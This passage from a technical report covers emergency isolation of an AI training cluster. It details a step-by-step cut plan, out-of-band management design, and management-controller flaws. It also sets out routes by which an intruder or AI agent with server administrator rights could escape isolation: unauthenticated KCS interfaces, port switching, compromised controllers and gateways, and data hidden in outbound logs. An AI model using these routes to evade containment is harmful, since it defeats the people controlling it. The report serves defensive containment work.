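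| Names and addresses | Programs can't find each other, and restarted servers may not get a network address | Name and address servers inside the cluster |
| Time | Clocks drift apart, so logins fail and logs no longer match | One local clock that every machine follows |
| Login | Administrators can't sign in | A local directory, emergency accounts and hardware keys |
| Certificates | Encrypted connections fail when certificates expire or programs can't check them | A certificate authority inside the cluster |
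| Licenses | Software stops when a grace period ends | A local license server or licenses that work offline |
| Software and settings | Staff can't reinstall a failed server | Local copies of software, firmware and configurations |
| Storage and backups | Jobs can't read data or save checkpoints | Enough storage inside the boundary |
| Cooling control | Cooling stops or can't adjust to the load | Controllers that work without the supplier, and staff who can run them |

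Many of these failures come late, so a disconnection test that lasts an hour would miss them. A login service outside the boundary fails at the first attempt to sign in, but a license may have a grace period of weeks. Many public certificates last 90 days or less and would expire during three months of isolation. Clock drift can also cause login failures. If one server's clock gains four seconds a day on another's, they will be five minutes apart after 75 days, and five minutes is the usual limit for Kerberos, a common login system.

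The Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. An operator could also look for failures that take time to appear by listing every expiry date and moving the clocks forward on a test system.

Some replacements create new problems. Many sites get the time from navigation satellites through a radio receiver, which is strictly an inbound path because it accepts signals from outside. The operator should either list the receiver as a retained link or disconnect it and let the local clock run alone. A local copy of the login directory includes any accounts that an intruder has already stolen, so the operator should create new emergency accounts with separate credentials and disable all the other accounts.

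If the cooling supplier normally adjusts the pumps remotely, a technician has to come to the site to do it once the link is cut. The NCSC advises operators to check that their contracts allow for this. In a wider emergency, the supplier's other customers may be asking for the same technicians.

### What happens to the work

A training run at a single site may carry on normally until a server fails. Restarting the job may then require a software package, a license check or a login that the running job had not needed for days. Some jobs also send progress figures to an outside service. Depending on their code, these jobs may ignore the lost connection, store the figures for later, or stop.

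A training run that spans several sites usually stops soon after the link between them is cut. In the common design, all the GPUs combine their results after every training step, so each site waits for the others' results until the software times out. In other designs, the sites train separately and combine results only occasionally. These runs could continue for a time after a cut, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge, and engineers might have to discard the work done since the last combination. With either design, every site needs its own recent checkpoint. Without one, the isolated site can't restart the job, and the others may lose their progress too.

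Cutting the links immediately makes a public model service unreachable, though the model is still loaded and ready to answer. If the company runs the same model elsewhere, it can send users there, but the remaining sites may not have enough capacity. Cutting off one cluster doesn't stop copies of the model at other sites, or any programs the model has already started on outside machines. When the links return, users and their software may all try to reconnect at once, a surge Facebook's engineers had to plan for in 2021, so it is safer to restore the service in stages.

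### A plan for the example cluster

Suppose that something inside the example cluster is sending data out and that the operator can't rule out an intruder on the border routers. The operator wants partial isolation, with only the administrators' gateway left open. Local replacements for the outside services are already running, and the shift leader has a printed plan. It goes in this order:

1. **Send one technician to the border routers and another to the cooling plant.** Walking is the slowest part of the next few steps, so it starts first. Nobody waits for the technicians to arrive before going on.
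2. **Apply the prepared access list to all five outside ports on the border routers.** These serve the four carrier circuits and the private link. The block takes seconds and may stop the data at once. If an intruder controls the routers it may do nothing, so the plan doesn't rely on it.
3. **End every session on the gateway and admit only the emergency accounts.** An intruder who loses the main links is likely to try the gateway next. It leads to the out-of-band network, from which someone could undo the settings made in the second step.
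4. **Remove the optics from all four carrier circuits, without a pause between the two routers.** The internet links come first because they are open to the most people and can probably carry the most data. If the technician disconnected only one router, traffic could move to the other automatically, as the designers intended.
5. **Remove the optic from the private link.** This follows immediately, because the sister site may have its own internet connection and traffic could take that way out. It comes after the carrier circuits because it may interrupt the sister site's work, and the shift leader needs a minute to warn the staff there.
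6. **Unplug the cable between the building network and the out-of-band network.** The second technician has reached the cooling plant by now and can watch the pumps. Making this cut earlier would risk losing sight of the cooling while megawatts of equipment were running. It also breaks the path from the modem to the servers.
7. **Disconnect any supplier's communications equipment in the cooling plant.** The technician finds the modem here. The search comes late because it could take an hour, and the previous step has already protected the servers. It is still necessary, since someone on the phone network could otherwise stop the pumps.
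8. **Check for remaining paths before declaring the cluster isolated.** A check made earlier would be out of date after the next cut.
9. **Close the gateway if the operator no longer trusts it.** This leaves the cluster fully isolated, provided that no other path remains. It comes last because it shuts out every expert who isn't in the building.

If a technician is already at the border routers when the alarm comes, the fourth and fifth steps should go first. An access list has no advantage when the technician can unplug the optics by hand, and changing the settings might warn an intruder who is watching the router.

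Reconnecting the cluster should require more people than disconnecting it, as in Guillotine. At the example cluster, the shift leader can order the cut alone. The optics then go into a cabinet with two locks, and two managers each hold the key to one.

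## Keeping control through out-of-band management

An operator who has cut a cluster's external links still has to control its machines. Staff must be able to read a server's console, which shows what the machine is doing even when its operating system no longer responds over the network. They must be able to turn servers off, whether to stop a harmful program or because the coolant has stopped flowing, and turn them on again later. They also have to monitor temperatures and may need to change an internal switch's settings, for example to separate a suspect rack from the others. All of this requires logging in, possibly when the usual login service is outside the cluster and can't be reached.

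Operators can do much of this work through in-band management, since the networks inside the cluster keep running. For everyday use, Cisco recommends trying in-band access first, then a device's management port, then its console. During an investigation, starting with the management port or the console makes more sense, because an intruder or an AI agent on the servers may be able to interfere with in-band traffic.

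### The path of one command

Suppose that a server in the example cluster has frozen, and an administrator in another building wants to restart it. The command travels like this:

1. The administrator opens an encrypted connection from a workstation to the gateway host and logs in with a password and a hardware key. Engineers also call this host a jump server or bastion. It is the only machine on the management side that accepts connections from outside, and it records what each person does.
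2. From the gateway, the administrator opens a second connection, addressed to the frozen server's management controller. A management router lets it through because the router's access list admits traffic from the gateway.
3. The router forwards the packets to a management switch near the server's rack, and the switch delivers them to the controller's own network port.
4. The controller checks the administrator's account, either against its own list or by querying a login server, and confirms that the account may control the power.
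5. The controller signals the power circuits on the server's main board, and the server restarts.
6. The controller's reply returns through the switch, the router and the gateway. The administrator then opens the console by the same route and reads the startup messages.

The exchange takes seconds and doesn't touch the compute fabric, but it fails if the gateway, the router, the switch or the login server is unavailable. Cisco therefore recommends two management routers and two management switches at every site, with each switch wired to a different router and each device powered by two circuits. It also recommends fixed network addresses, so no device needs an address server. Login and logging services, it says, should be dedicated to the management network or at least reachable within it.

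### Separate hardware or a shared network

*Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), compares two ways to build a management network. With physical segmentation, every device has a dedicated port that leads to separate management switches, and administrators' workstations connect to nothing else. With virtual segmentation, management traffic shares cables and switches with ordinary traffic. The NSA considers the physical design the most secure and the virtual one an acceptable way to save money for owners who have assessed their risks. For both designs, it recommends encrypting all management traffic and giving administrators at least two dedicated hosts to work from.

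The NSA also warns that if the management and production networks use the same login server, an intruder who takes over that server can move from one network to the other. Designers of virtual networks often overlook this flaw.

Separate hardware also lets an operator turn off suspect production switches without cutting off the administrators. Cisco advises against ever sending management traffic through the devices it controls. NVIDIA's reference design seems to break this rule because its out-of-band network is virtual. Full separation need not cost much, since the design already includes dedicated one-gigabit switches next to the equipment and would mainly need additional switches and routers to connect them. Cisco also suggests reusing retired production equipment if the manufacturer still supports it.

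### Serial consoles and networked controllers

A serial console is an older and simpler way to manage a device than a management controller. A cable runs from each device's console port to a console server, where an administrator can type commands into any connected device. The cable carries text instead of network packets. For critical devices such as border routers and firewalls, the NSA recommends using only serial connections or console switches, because a compromised router then can't use its management port to reach other equipment on the management network. The console server is itself a valuable target, since anyone who controls it can type commands into every device attached to it.

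A management controller can turn off a frozen server and report its temperature, neither of which a serial cable can normally do. That broad control also makes a security flaw in the controller more serious. An AI cluster probably needs management controllers for its servers and serial consoles for its network equipment. The parts list for NVIDIA's reference design includes 140 InfiniBand and Ethernet switches, so three 48-port console servers could serve them all.

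### Ways in from outside

Since June 2023, CISA's binding directive *BOD 23-02* has required US civilian agencies to keep management interfaces off the public internet. It covers devices such as routers, switches, firewalls and management controllers, but it includes serial ports only if a console server makes them reachable over a network. After identifying an exposed interface, an agency has 14 days to remove it from the internet or put a separate access control point in front of it.

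The directive doesn't bind private AI companies, and an operator could follow it without coming close to isolating a cluster. CISA allows a management interface to be reachable from anywhere inside an agency's own network, and it lets agencies use firewalls and virtual networks to remove the interface from the internet. The NSA is stricter. It recommends that nobody manage a device over an untrusted network, including the organization's own production network, without a strong encrypted tunnel.

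An operator then has to choose how administrators will reach the gateway during an incident, if they can reach it from outside at all.

| Way in | Main advantage | Main weakness | Strongest isolation possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated line | Doesn't need the border routers | Depends on a carrier and on the security of the far end | Partial |
| Cellular link | Works when the site's cables fail | Adds a radio path that staff may forget to close | Partial |
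| On-site access only | Needs no outside connection | Experts elsewhere can't help directly | Full |

A dedicated line is useful only if it is independent. In *Disaster Recovery Process*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Mauch (2021) pointed out that most out-of-band systems "_are_ the internet". A line from a second carrier may also share a duct or a building with the first carrier's line. Cisco advises designing the management circuits so that no two share a single point of failure.

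For large sites, Cisco suggests a cellular router as protection against a catastrophic failure. For the most critical sites, it recommends a design that runs the software controlling these routers in a public cloud. This design suits a telecoms company that has lost its own network, but the use of a cellular link in an isolated cluster is disputed. An operator who keeps one has to list it as a retained link and trust the cloud service that controls it.

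### Isambard-AI in 2024

Two papers from 2024 describe management access at Isambard-AI, a British AI supercomputer, in unusual detail. The cluster then had only the 168 GPUs of its first phase.

*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes a management network that nobody can reach directly from the internet or from the parts of the system that researchers use. The design assumes about 20 administrators, each with an account used only for administration. An administrator logs in with a hardware key through a public cloud provider's identity service. Another service in the cloud then issues a short-lived access token, which admits the administrator to an encrypted private network built with Tailscale, and from there to a gateway host that serves only the cluster's management functions. Individual services require further permission, and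 no account controls everything.

These layers should make a stolen password nearly useless. They also seem to make administrators dependent on the site's outside links, since the tokens come from the cloud. If somebody cut those links, administrators couldn't replace their tokens when they expired. This is an inference from the design, not a reported failure. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, the cluster's management software can also use local accounts, so a fallback inside the boundary is technically possible.

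The private network for administrators also has a kill switch, which people outside the Isambard team can operate. Alam and colleagues intend it for emergencies that require containing a threat at once. It would work well against an intruder using an administrator's account, but it would also lock out the real administrators, who would then need on-site access.

### Facebook, October 2021

Large companies have lost their management access in an emergency. On October 4, 2021, staff at Facebook (now Meta) ran a routine command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the private network between its data centers. The command disconnected the entire backbone. A bug kept the software that checks such commands from blocking it. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a Meta reliability engineer.

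Facebook (2021) confirmed the next day that the out-of-band network had gone down along with the main one, but did not explain why. Losing the name servers also disabled many of the tools engineers normally used to investigate outages. The technicians had to get past the data centers' security and then work on routers designed to resist tampering even by someone with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees' digital badges stopped working, which locked them out of their offices. Facebook's account doesn't mention badges, so this detail is less certain than the rest.

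Facebook concluded that better everyday security justified the slower repair. The owner of an AI cluster would probably agree, because the weights are so valuable, but can shorten the delay by deciding in advance who may open which cabinet in an emergency.

Power consumption at individual data centers had also fallen by tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that restoring it suddenly could endanger its electrical systems. Staff therefore increased the load gradually, as they had practiced in drills that took whole regions offline. An AI cluster that draws 16 megawatts could pose a similar problem on a smaller scale, so its operators should restart the racks in groups.

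The drills had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone, and the company promised to look for ways to do so. Meta (2022) later described BellJar, a set of tools for testing whether a system can recover when the services it relies on are missing. Meta's engineers report in an article on @Scale, a conference site, that they found a basic coordination service in the wrong place in the recovery order and moved it under a different scheduler. They also made recovery drills mandatory, because major outages are so rare that engineers had little practice with the emergency tools.

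### Rogers, July 2022

The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a longer outage the following year. An independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), traces the failure to an upgrade on July 8, 2022, during which staff deleted a filter from some routers. Without the filter, those routers flooded the core routers with more routing information than they could hold, and the core crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, which Rogers restored gradually over about 26 hours.

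Rogers's management network ran over the same core, so it failed too. The company had no backup connection from another carrier to its operations center, and staff took two hours and seven minutes to get there. Rogers had to send technicians to remote sites to work on routers by hand. Many of them couldn't call one another because their phones used the Rogers network. Almost five hours into the outage, Rogers began sending out SIM cards from competing carriers.

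Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Engineers couldn't read the error logs on the failed routers, and they had made several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to reverse. At first they focused on the core routers that had crashed, but the mistake was in the routers that had flooded them. For a cluster operator, this is a reason to keep console access to every router and a written record of each change made during an isolation.

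Rogers has since built a physically and logically separate management network and connected some sites' consoles through other carriers. It gave SIM cards from other carriers to everyone on its incident teams. Xona Partners judged these and other measures satisfactory, but recommended drills that go beyond tabletop discussion, because Rogers' earlier drills had not exposed the missing backup links. According to CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the Canadian regulator, Rogers has confirmed that it carried out all the measures.

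One of the improvements, the automatic rollback Rogers has introduced on its core routers, could undo an isolation. Rollback restores the old settings when a change goes wrong. In a common form, the router waits for the engineer to confirm the change and reverses it if no confirmation arrives. But a command that closes a cluster's outside links may also disconnect the engineer who sent it, and the router would then reopen the links. An operator should disable rollback for the isolation commands or confirm them from a console inside the building.

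### Building access that survives the cut

Facebook and Rogers wanted to restore their connections, while the operator of an isolated cluster wants to keep them closed. Rogers' main remedy, more links through other carriers, therefore suits such a cluster poorly, since each link would be another path to the outside. The operator does still need management access that doesn't depend on the links it plans to cut. The Rogers case is strong evidence for this, and the Facebook case is weaker evidence because the reason its out-of-band access failed is unknown.

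The operator can check for such dependence by unplugging every outside link and trying each task from inside the building: reading a console, restarting a server, changing a switch setting, checking a temperature and logging in with an emergency account. Cisco recommends testing failover on the management network at least once a year.

The case for local credentials rests more on how login systems work than on these two outages, since neither company blamed a missing login server. Cisco recommends that devices accept a local account when they can't reach the service that checks a second login factor. An intruder could block that service to get around the second factor, so emergency passwords should be long and different on every device, and staff should change them after use. The reference design has at least 1,152 management controllers, which is too many passwords to remember. Staff could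 keep them in an encrypted list on a computer that never goes online, or on a sealed printout in a safe.

Other instructions should be on paper too. The day after Facebook's outage, Mauch urged network engineers to print a list of emergency contacts and test a backup conference system. A cluster's printed plan should also include a rack map and the management controllers' IP addresses, in case the name server fails. Staff need radios or phones that don't depend on the cluster's network.

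Someone who knows how to use the consoles also has to be in the building. If an operator had to wait as long as Rogers did for staff to arrive, an open one-gigabit link could send out nearly all of a one-terabyte set of weights in that time. The people on duty also need a way through the doors that doesn't rely on an online badge system.

At the example cluster, the most important addition is a workstation in a locked room, wired only to the out-of-band switches. The emergency accounts work on it without any outside service. If the shift leader closes the gateway, staff can still restart a server or shut down a rack from that room. They can't monitor the cooling plant from there, because the isolation plan calls for unplugging the building network from the out-of-band network. But the management controllers still report the temperature inside each server, and the technician at the pumps can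 report by radio.

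## Whether management access defeats the isolation

When an operator closes a cluster's uplinks but keeps the administrators' gateway open, one working path still joins the cluster to the outside. The strongest argument that this path defeats the isolation goes like this:

1. The management network reaches nearly every machine in the cluster.
2. Software on a server can often reach that server's management controller.
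3. A link that carries commands in also carries replies out.
4. So a capable intruder or AI system inside the cluster still has a route to the outside.

Most of the evidence comes from server manuals and from research on controllers in ordinary data centers, so applying it to AI clusters takes some inference.

### What the management network reaches

The management network is designed to reach nearly everything. Lenovo's *Management options*, part of the manual for a rack of NVIDIA GB300 systems, lists a dedicated management interface for every device. Even the switches that connect the GPUs have management controllers. In GB200 racks, NVIDIA also connects each of these controllers internally to the switch's operating system.

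An administrator can use the management controller on NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, to replace firmware and erase some logs, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. An intruder with the same access could destroy evidence that investigators need.

Two machines on the same network can't necessarily contact each other. The gateway has to reach all the controllers, but the controllers rarely need to reach one another, and an operator can set the switches to block traffic between them.

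### From a server to its controller

Servers have internal connections to their controllers so that administrators can update firmware or read sensors without using the network. One common type is the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) interface, a slow link on the main board. Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* explains that this link requires no authentication. Oracle's *Avoid Unauthenticated Host KCS Device Access* warns that an operating system user with access to it can create controller accounts and change passwords.

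Normally only the server's administrators have that access. An ordinary program or a sandboxed AI agent would first have to gain administrator rights on the server. After that, it might not need to exploit a flaw in the controller.

Some servers also have an internal network link to the controller. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes one on the DGX B300, and its example includes a username and password, so the link alone doesn't give control. But NVIDIA's controller manual shows an administrator changing the controller's network address from the server's operating system, using a command that contains no controller password. So software with administrator rights on that server can change at least some of the controller's settings.

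The network ports can create another connection, because some controllers share a port with the server's ordinary traffic and others switch to a shared port when their own loses its link. Supermicro (2014), a server manufacturer, made this switching the default and warned that unplugging the dedicated cable doesn't stop access through the shared port. Some products still use shared ports. *DSS-G sharing IPMI network* (Buzzard, 2026), a mailing-list message from June, quotes documentation for a cluster storage system that recommends sharing the port. Buzzard, an administrator, wanted the two networks strictly separate.

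If a technician turns off the out-of-band switches to protect the controllers, any controller that changes ports will appear on the in-band network, where a compromised server may be able to reach it. NVIDIA's DGX B200 has a dedicated management port, according to NVIDIA's *Security*, but the operator has to check every model in the building, including the storage servers.

### Flaws in the controllers

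A controller that requires a password may still have a flaw that lets an intruder in without one. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed such a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to many server manufacturers. The controller could treat a request from elsewhere as one from its own server and grant full administrative access.

On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first controller flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Federal agencies had until July 16 to apply the manufacturer's remedy or, if none was available, to stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation but didn't identify the victims, so the listing shows that attackers use such flaws but not how often.

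Eclypsium also warns that an attacker could spread from one controller across a management network and force thousands of servers into endless restarts. The company sells protection against such attacks, and the one it describes is hypothetical. It is plausible, though, because attackers can exploit the flaw over a network, and controllers often share one.

NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI controller firmware that is common in data centers, and wrote working exploits for nine. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes badly protected passwords, memory errors and a lack of standard defenses. The researchers also broke into a server's operating system from its controller, without an account on that system. An intruder who spreads from one controller to others could therefore take over their servers too.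 NVIDIA gave AMI the details so it could fix the flaws, and recommends updating controllers promptly and monitoring them closely.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) records a flaw in newer AI servers, NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Someone with administrative control of a server's main controller could also take over the HGX Management Controller, a second controller that manages the GPUs. At least some of the affected firmware was a development version, so an updated server may not have the flaw.

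In August 2026, HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, presented a scan of 126,761 controllers on internal networks. TechSpot reported that nearly 29% had at least one critical vulnerability. Moore also announced more than a dozen new flaws, which affect products including NVIDIA systems based on OpenBMC, an open-source controller program. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* says the flaws may let attackers get around network segmentation. Many require a login, but an attacker may be able to combine them with others that don't.

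The scan behind the 29% figure covered many kinds of organizations, so the figure is not the chance that any one server in an AI cluster is vulnerable. A cluster bought in one order probably runs the same firmware on every server, so either nearly all its controllers have a given flaw or nearly none do. The operator can find out which by checking one controller of each model, but an intruder who gets into one controller may be able to get into the rest in the same way.

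Reinstalling the operating system on a compromised server may not remove the intruder. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes ILObleed, malware in a server's management controller that survived reinstallation and replacement disks. The article also reports two 2025 flaws in Supermicro controllers that, according to the company that found them, could give an attacker similar persistence, including in AI data centers. Investigators therefore have to check the controller's firmware before trusting a server again.

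### From a controller to the outside

Ordinary management links carry data out of the cluster. An administrator who opens a console sees whatever text the server produces, and a program that controls the server can choose that text. The same is true of a console connected by serial cable.

An operator could build a link that carries only commands, but most management software relies on replies. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, can disrupt operations by dropping the handshakes that open connections. Staff could send a simple power-off signal over a one-way link, but they couldn't use it to confirm that the server had turned off.

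However, replies go only to whoever sent the command. If a program prints a secret on the console, the secret reaches the administrator's screen. To send it to anyone else, the intruder must control the gateway or the administrator's workstation, or have an accomplice who can see the session.

The argument that management access defeats the isolation proves that a path exists, which anyone who claims only partial isolation already admits. Using that path from inside the cluster takes several steps, and the operator can block each of them.

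| What an intruder on a server needs | What can prevent it |
|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the server | Sandboxes, software updates and limited accounts |
| Control of the management controller | A disabled internal interface and current firmware |
| A connection from the controller to the gateway | Network rules that let controllers only answer requests |
| Control of the gateway or a workstation, or an accomplice | Hardware keys, dedicated workstations and a separate login server |
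| An open link from the gateway to the outside | An unplugged cable |

Multiplying the odds of each step would be a mistake because the steps are not independent. One stolen password that works on both the servers and the gateway would get an attacker through several of them at once.

An intruder who controls the management network might also bypass the gateway by reopening a carrier circuit that the operator closed only by changing settings.

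### Closing the route, and the price

The easiest protection is to close the internal connections before an incident. Lenovo strongly recommends disabling the KCS interface if no software on the server needs it. Some of Lenovo's own update tools need it, so the company offers a setting that opens it for a few minutes during an update. NVIDIA has comparable settings that restrict a server's access to its BlueField network card. According to Oracle's *Avoid Unauthenticated Host KCS Device Access* (2019), operators of some older servers don't have these options and have to limit who gets administrator rights instead.

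Port switching should be turned off at the same time. ServeTheHome, a publication about server hardware, reported that every controller it had seen could be set to use only its dedicated port. But One Identity, which sells security appliances, explains that administrators can change this setting from the appliance's own command line, so an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it back if the internal interface stays open. ServeTheHome suggests blocking the controllers' addresses on the ordinary network as a second barrier.

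Controllers need updates even when they are unplugged. According to SecurityWeek, joint guidance that the NSA and CISA issued in 2023 warns that someone may accidentally connect a controller that everyone has been ignoring. When it announced the guidance, the NSA (2023) said that organizations frequently overlook controllers' defenses.

That guidance also recommends putting controllers on their own virtual network. Moore goes further and advises giving each controller a separate connection, so that none can contact another. In a cluster with 1,152 controllers, this removes 662,976 possible connections between pairs of controllers and leaves 1,152 connections to the gateway. CISA accepts a similar design, with the management network split into small segments behind an access control point. The operator should also block controllers from starting connections to the outside, a practice ServeTheHome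 describes as long-standing. All of these rules depend on the switches and routers that enforce them.

For critical network devices, the operator can use serial consoles instead, as the NSA recommends.

| Measure | Cost in speed | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the internal interface and port switching | None in an incident, but some updates take longer | Some tools stop working, and a broken cable cuts off a controller |
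| Stop controllers from contacting one another | Almost none | Tools that rely on such contact need exceptions |
| Use only serial consoles | Many tasks take longer | Usually no power control or temperature readings |
| Require a person on site | Minutes if staff are there, possibly hours if not | Experts elsewhere can only advise |
| Connect the gateway only while in use | Minutes for each session | No remote monitoring between sessions |

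Requiring a person on site is the only measure in the table that removes the outside path completely. An expert elsewhere can still help by telephone, and the person at the keyboard can question an instruction before typing it.

Connecting the gateway only when needed helps more against outsiders than against a program already running on a server in the cluster, which can wait for the next session. If administrators use the gateway for two hours a week, it is connected about 1.2% of the time, so an outsider who tries it at random will usually find it disconnected.

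Temporary access also tends to outlast its purpose. Zscaler, a security company, describes a factory that gives a supplier access for one repair, but the supplier can reach more than intended and the exceptions remain afterward. Someone in the building should unplug the gateway's outside cable after each session rather than rely on a setting, which is easier to forget.

### Cellular backup

Suppliers sell cellular links so that administrators can still reach their equipment when the main connections fail. Cutting a cluster's uplinks therefore leaves these links working.

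Cutting a cluster's uplink may activate a management connection to the outside. A Tripp Lite console server manual describes one mode in which the cellular connection is always on so that an administrator can connect, and another in which the console server dials out automatically when a test message gets no answer. If the test depends on the uplink, cutting the uplink makes the test fail, and the console server dials out because it can't distinguish deliberate isolation from an outage.

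The case for keeping the link is that someone may urgently need to control the machines when nobody is on site. Vertiv, an equipment supplier, says such a link keeps managers in control during a power cut and saves them a 2 a.m. drive to the data center. A cellular link also bypasses the border routers, so it may still work if an intruder has taken them over. Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker, lists LTE, a mobile data standard, as an example of a secure network for out-of-band access. Rogers's outage also supports keeping the link, although Rogers, unlike the operator of an isolated cluster, wanted to reconnect.

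Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate best supports removing the link. It tells operators to treat any carrier's service as "untrusted and potentially hostile" and to disable remote access to management zones from less trusted networks. It allows an exception for critical networks spread over a large area, which may have to send management traffic over a carrier's network with strong, dedicated encryption. That exception is much harder to justify for a cluster in one building.

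A compromise is to keep the cellular equipment on site but turned off, so that it provides no path until someone powers it on. Cradlepoint, another supplier, gives the example of a financial company that could attach cellular adapters to its console ports temporarily, in line with its security rules. But Lantronix's *Cellular out-of-band* warns that faults in a backup link, such as a console cable that a colleague unplugged and didn't put back, can go unnoticed until somebody needs the link. Lantronix sells such links, but the problem is real, and an idle link needs regular tests. A ten-minute test each month would open the path for two hours a year.

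Deciding who can turn on the equipment for the management link is hard. If someone has to do it on site, administrators can't use the link when the building is empty, though a person who is there can turn it on so that remote experts can help. If administrators can turn it on through the management network, an intruder on that network may be able to do the same.

Whether to keep a cellular backup link depends mainly on whether anyone is on site. A cluster staffed day and night gains little from the link, and its owner should remove it, or at most keep it unpowered in a locked cabinet with automatic dialing disabled. If a site is often empty, a permanent link may be justified, because without it the owner could go hours with no way to turn off a dangerous machine. The owner then has to route the link through the gateway and accept that the cluster is only partially isolated. The example cluster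 has a shift leader and technicians in the building, so it doesn't need a permanent link.

### Which adversaries can use the route

Management access does not always defeat isolation. The workstation in the example cluster's locked room, for instance, adds no path to the outside. An intruder who took over every controller in the cluster would still need some other link to send data out.

Management access can still defeat the isolation if the gateway has a live two-way link. An adversary with administrator rights on a server could get out through that link if it had the skill to take over the controller and then the gateway. An operator should assume that state-backed intruders and strong AI agents have that skill. State-backed intruders have already compromised routers around the world. No person directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an operator can't assume that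 an agent would need human help.

Less capable adversaries should find the route much harder. A program without administrator rights can't normally use the KCS interface, and a thief with only a password can't pass a gateway that also requires a hardware key. This assessment assumes up-to-date firmware and controllers that can't contact one another, and it is based on how the parts work rather than on trials on real clusters.

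An intruder who controls an administrator's workstation doesn't need to exploit the flaws in the servers or controllers. Once the administrator logs in with the hardware key, the intruder may be able to use the same session to send commands and read the replies. Updating the controllers won't prevent this. The operator has to end the session and move the administrator to a different, trusted machine.

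At the example cluster, the shift leader should therefore decide whether to close the gateway based on where the intruder may have been. If the only evidence is a stolen password, the gateway can stay open for the emergency accounts. If an intruder or AI agent may have had administrator rights on any server, the shift leader should close the gateway at once rather than as the last step of the plan. Staff should then work from the locked room until they have checked the controllers.

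## Getting monitoring data and evidence out

Isolating a cluster also makes it harder to monitor from outside. The Australian Signals Directorate lists "reduced external visibility" among the risks of isolation, and this may be a serious problem for an AI cluster's owner because the people who investigate incidents often work elsewhere. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) notes that responders may be spread around the world. They can include the company's own staff, a contractor that monitors its systems, and law enforcement.

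These people want alarms, such as a warning that a rack is overheating, and logs, which are the records programs keep of what they have done. They also want traffic records, which list the machines that exchanged data, when, and how much. They may also want a console session, in which they type commands into a machine and read the results.

| What outside staff want | Can it travel one way? | What they can't do without a way back |
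|---|---|---|
| Alarms and temperatures | Yes | Silence an alarm or adjust the equipment |
| Logs and traffic records | Yes | Ask for details that nobody chose to send |
| Full copies of network traffic | Yes, but they are large and may contain secrets | Choose which traffic to copy |
| A view of a console | Yes | Type anything |
| A working console session | No | Not applicable |

The NCSC advises industrial sites to copy their plant readings one way to a server in a buffer zone, where office staff can query the copy. If an AI cluster's logs were handled the same way, investigators could search them as often as they liked without sending anything into the cluster. They would need a live connection only for information missing from the copy, and they could often get that by telephoning someone in the building instead.

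### How a data diode works

A data diode usually consists of a sending unit and a receiving unit joined by a single optical fiber. OT Security Notes (2026), lecture notes on industrial security, stresses that there is no return fiber. The sending unit has a light source and the receiving unit has a light sensor, so nobody can reverse the flow by changing a setting. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on electricity networks, argues that this physical limit gives a stronger guarantee than a firewall's logic. It adds that diodes seldom need patches, although the computers at either end still do.

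Most network software can't work directly over a one-way link such as a data diode because it relies on replies. TCP, the protocol that carries most ordinary connections, requires two machines to exchange short messages to open a connection. The receiver then confirms the data as it arrives, and the sender repeats anything unconfirmed. Across a diode, the opening message arrives but the reply can't return, so the sender eventually gives up. UDP, a simpler protocol, doesn't need replies and can cross a diode unaided. Some logging software already uses UDP, but file transfers and database copies usually don't.

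Proxies, which are programs that stand in for the machine at the far end, solve this problem. A log file would cross the diode like this:

1. A server in the cluster opens an ordinary TCP connection to the sending proxy. The proxy completes the handshake and confirms the data, as the real destination would.
2. The sending proxy takes the data out of the connection, puts it into numbered UDP packets and adds some redundant data.
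3. The packets cross the fiber.
4. The receiving proxy puts the packets in order and uses the redundant data to rebuild any that went missing. Engineers call this forward error correction.
5. The receiving proxy opens a separate TCP connection to the log server and delivers the file. The log server's replies go no further than this proxy.

The server in the cluster gets its confirmation from the sending proxy, so it can't detect whether the log server received anything. If the receiving proxy crashes, the cluster will keep sending logs and report no error. The operator needs to keep a local copy of the logs for a time and have the receiving side check the packet numbers for gaps. Sending a short test message every minute would also distinguish a broken link from an idle one. When data is missing, someone outside has to phone the site and ask for it to be resent.

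*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) tested transfers with several free programs. With one setting, even a small transfer took at least a second, because the receiving program waited for a second without data before stopping. The paper also describes a proxy for MQTT, a protocol common in sensor networks, that lets an office network read data from a protected network without exposing the protected network to attack.

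An inexpensive diode of this kind would be useful for testing which logs arrive intact. For the real link, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls for diodes that have passed a security evaluation, and requires a more demanding evaluation for secret networks. Those rules are for government systems, but an owner who fears that a state may try to steal its model weights has good reason to follow them.

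### What a diode lets through

A diode controls only the direction of data, so an intruder inside the cluster can hide stolen data among the logs, and the diode will carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) covers larger systems that combine diodes with filters to pass data between networks of different trust. It warns that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so even these systems can only reduce how much gets through.

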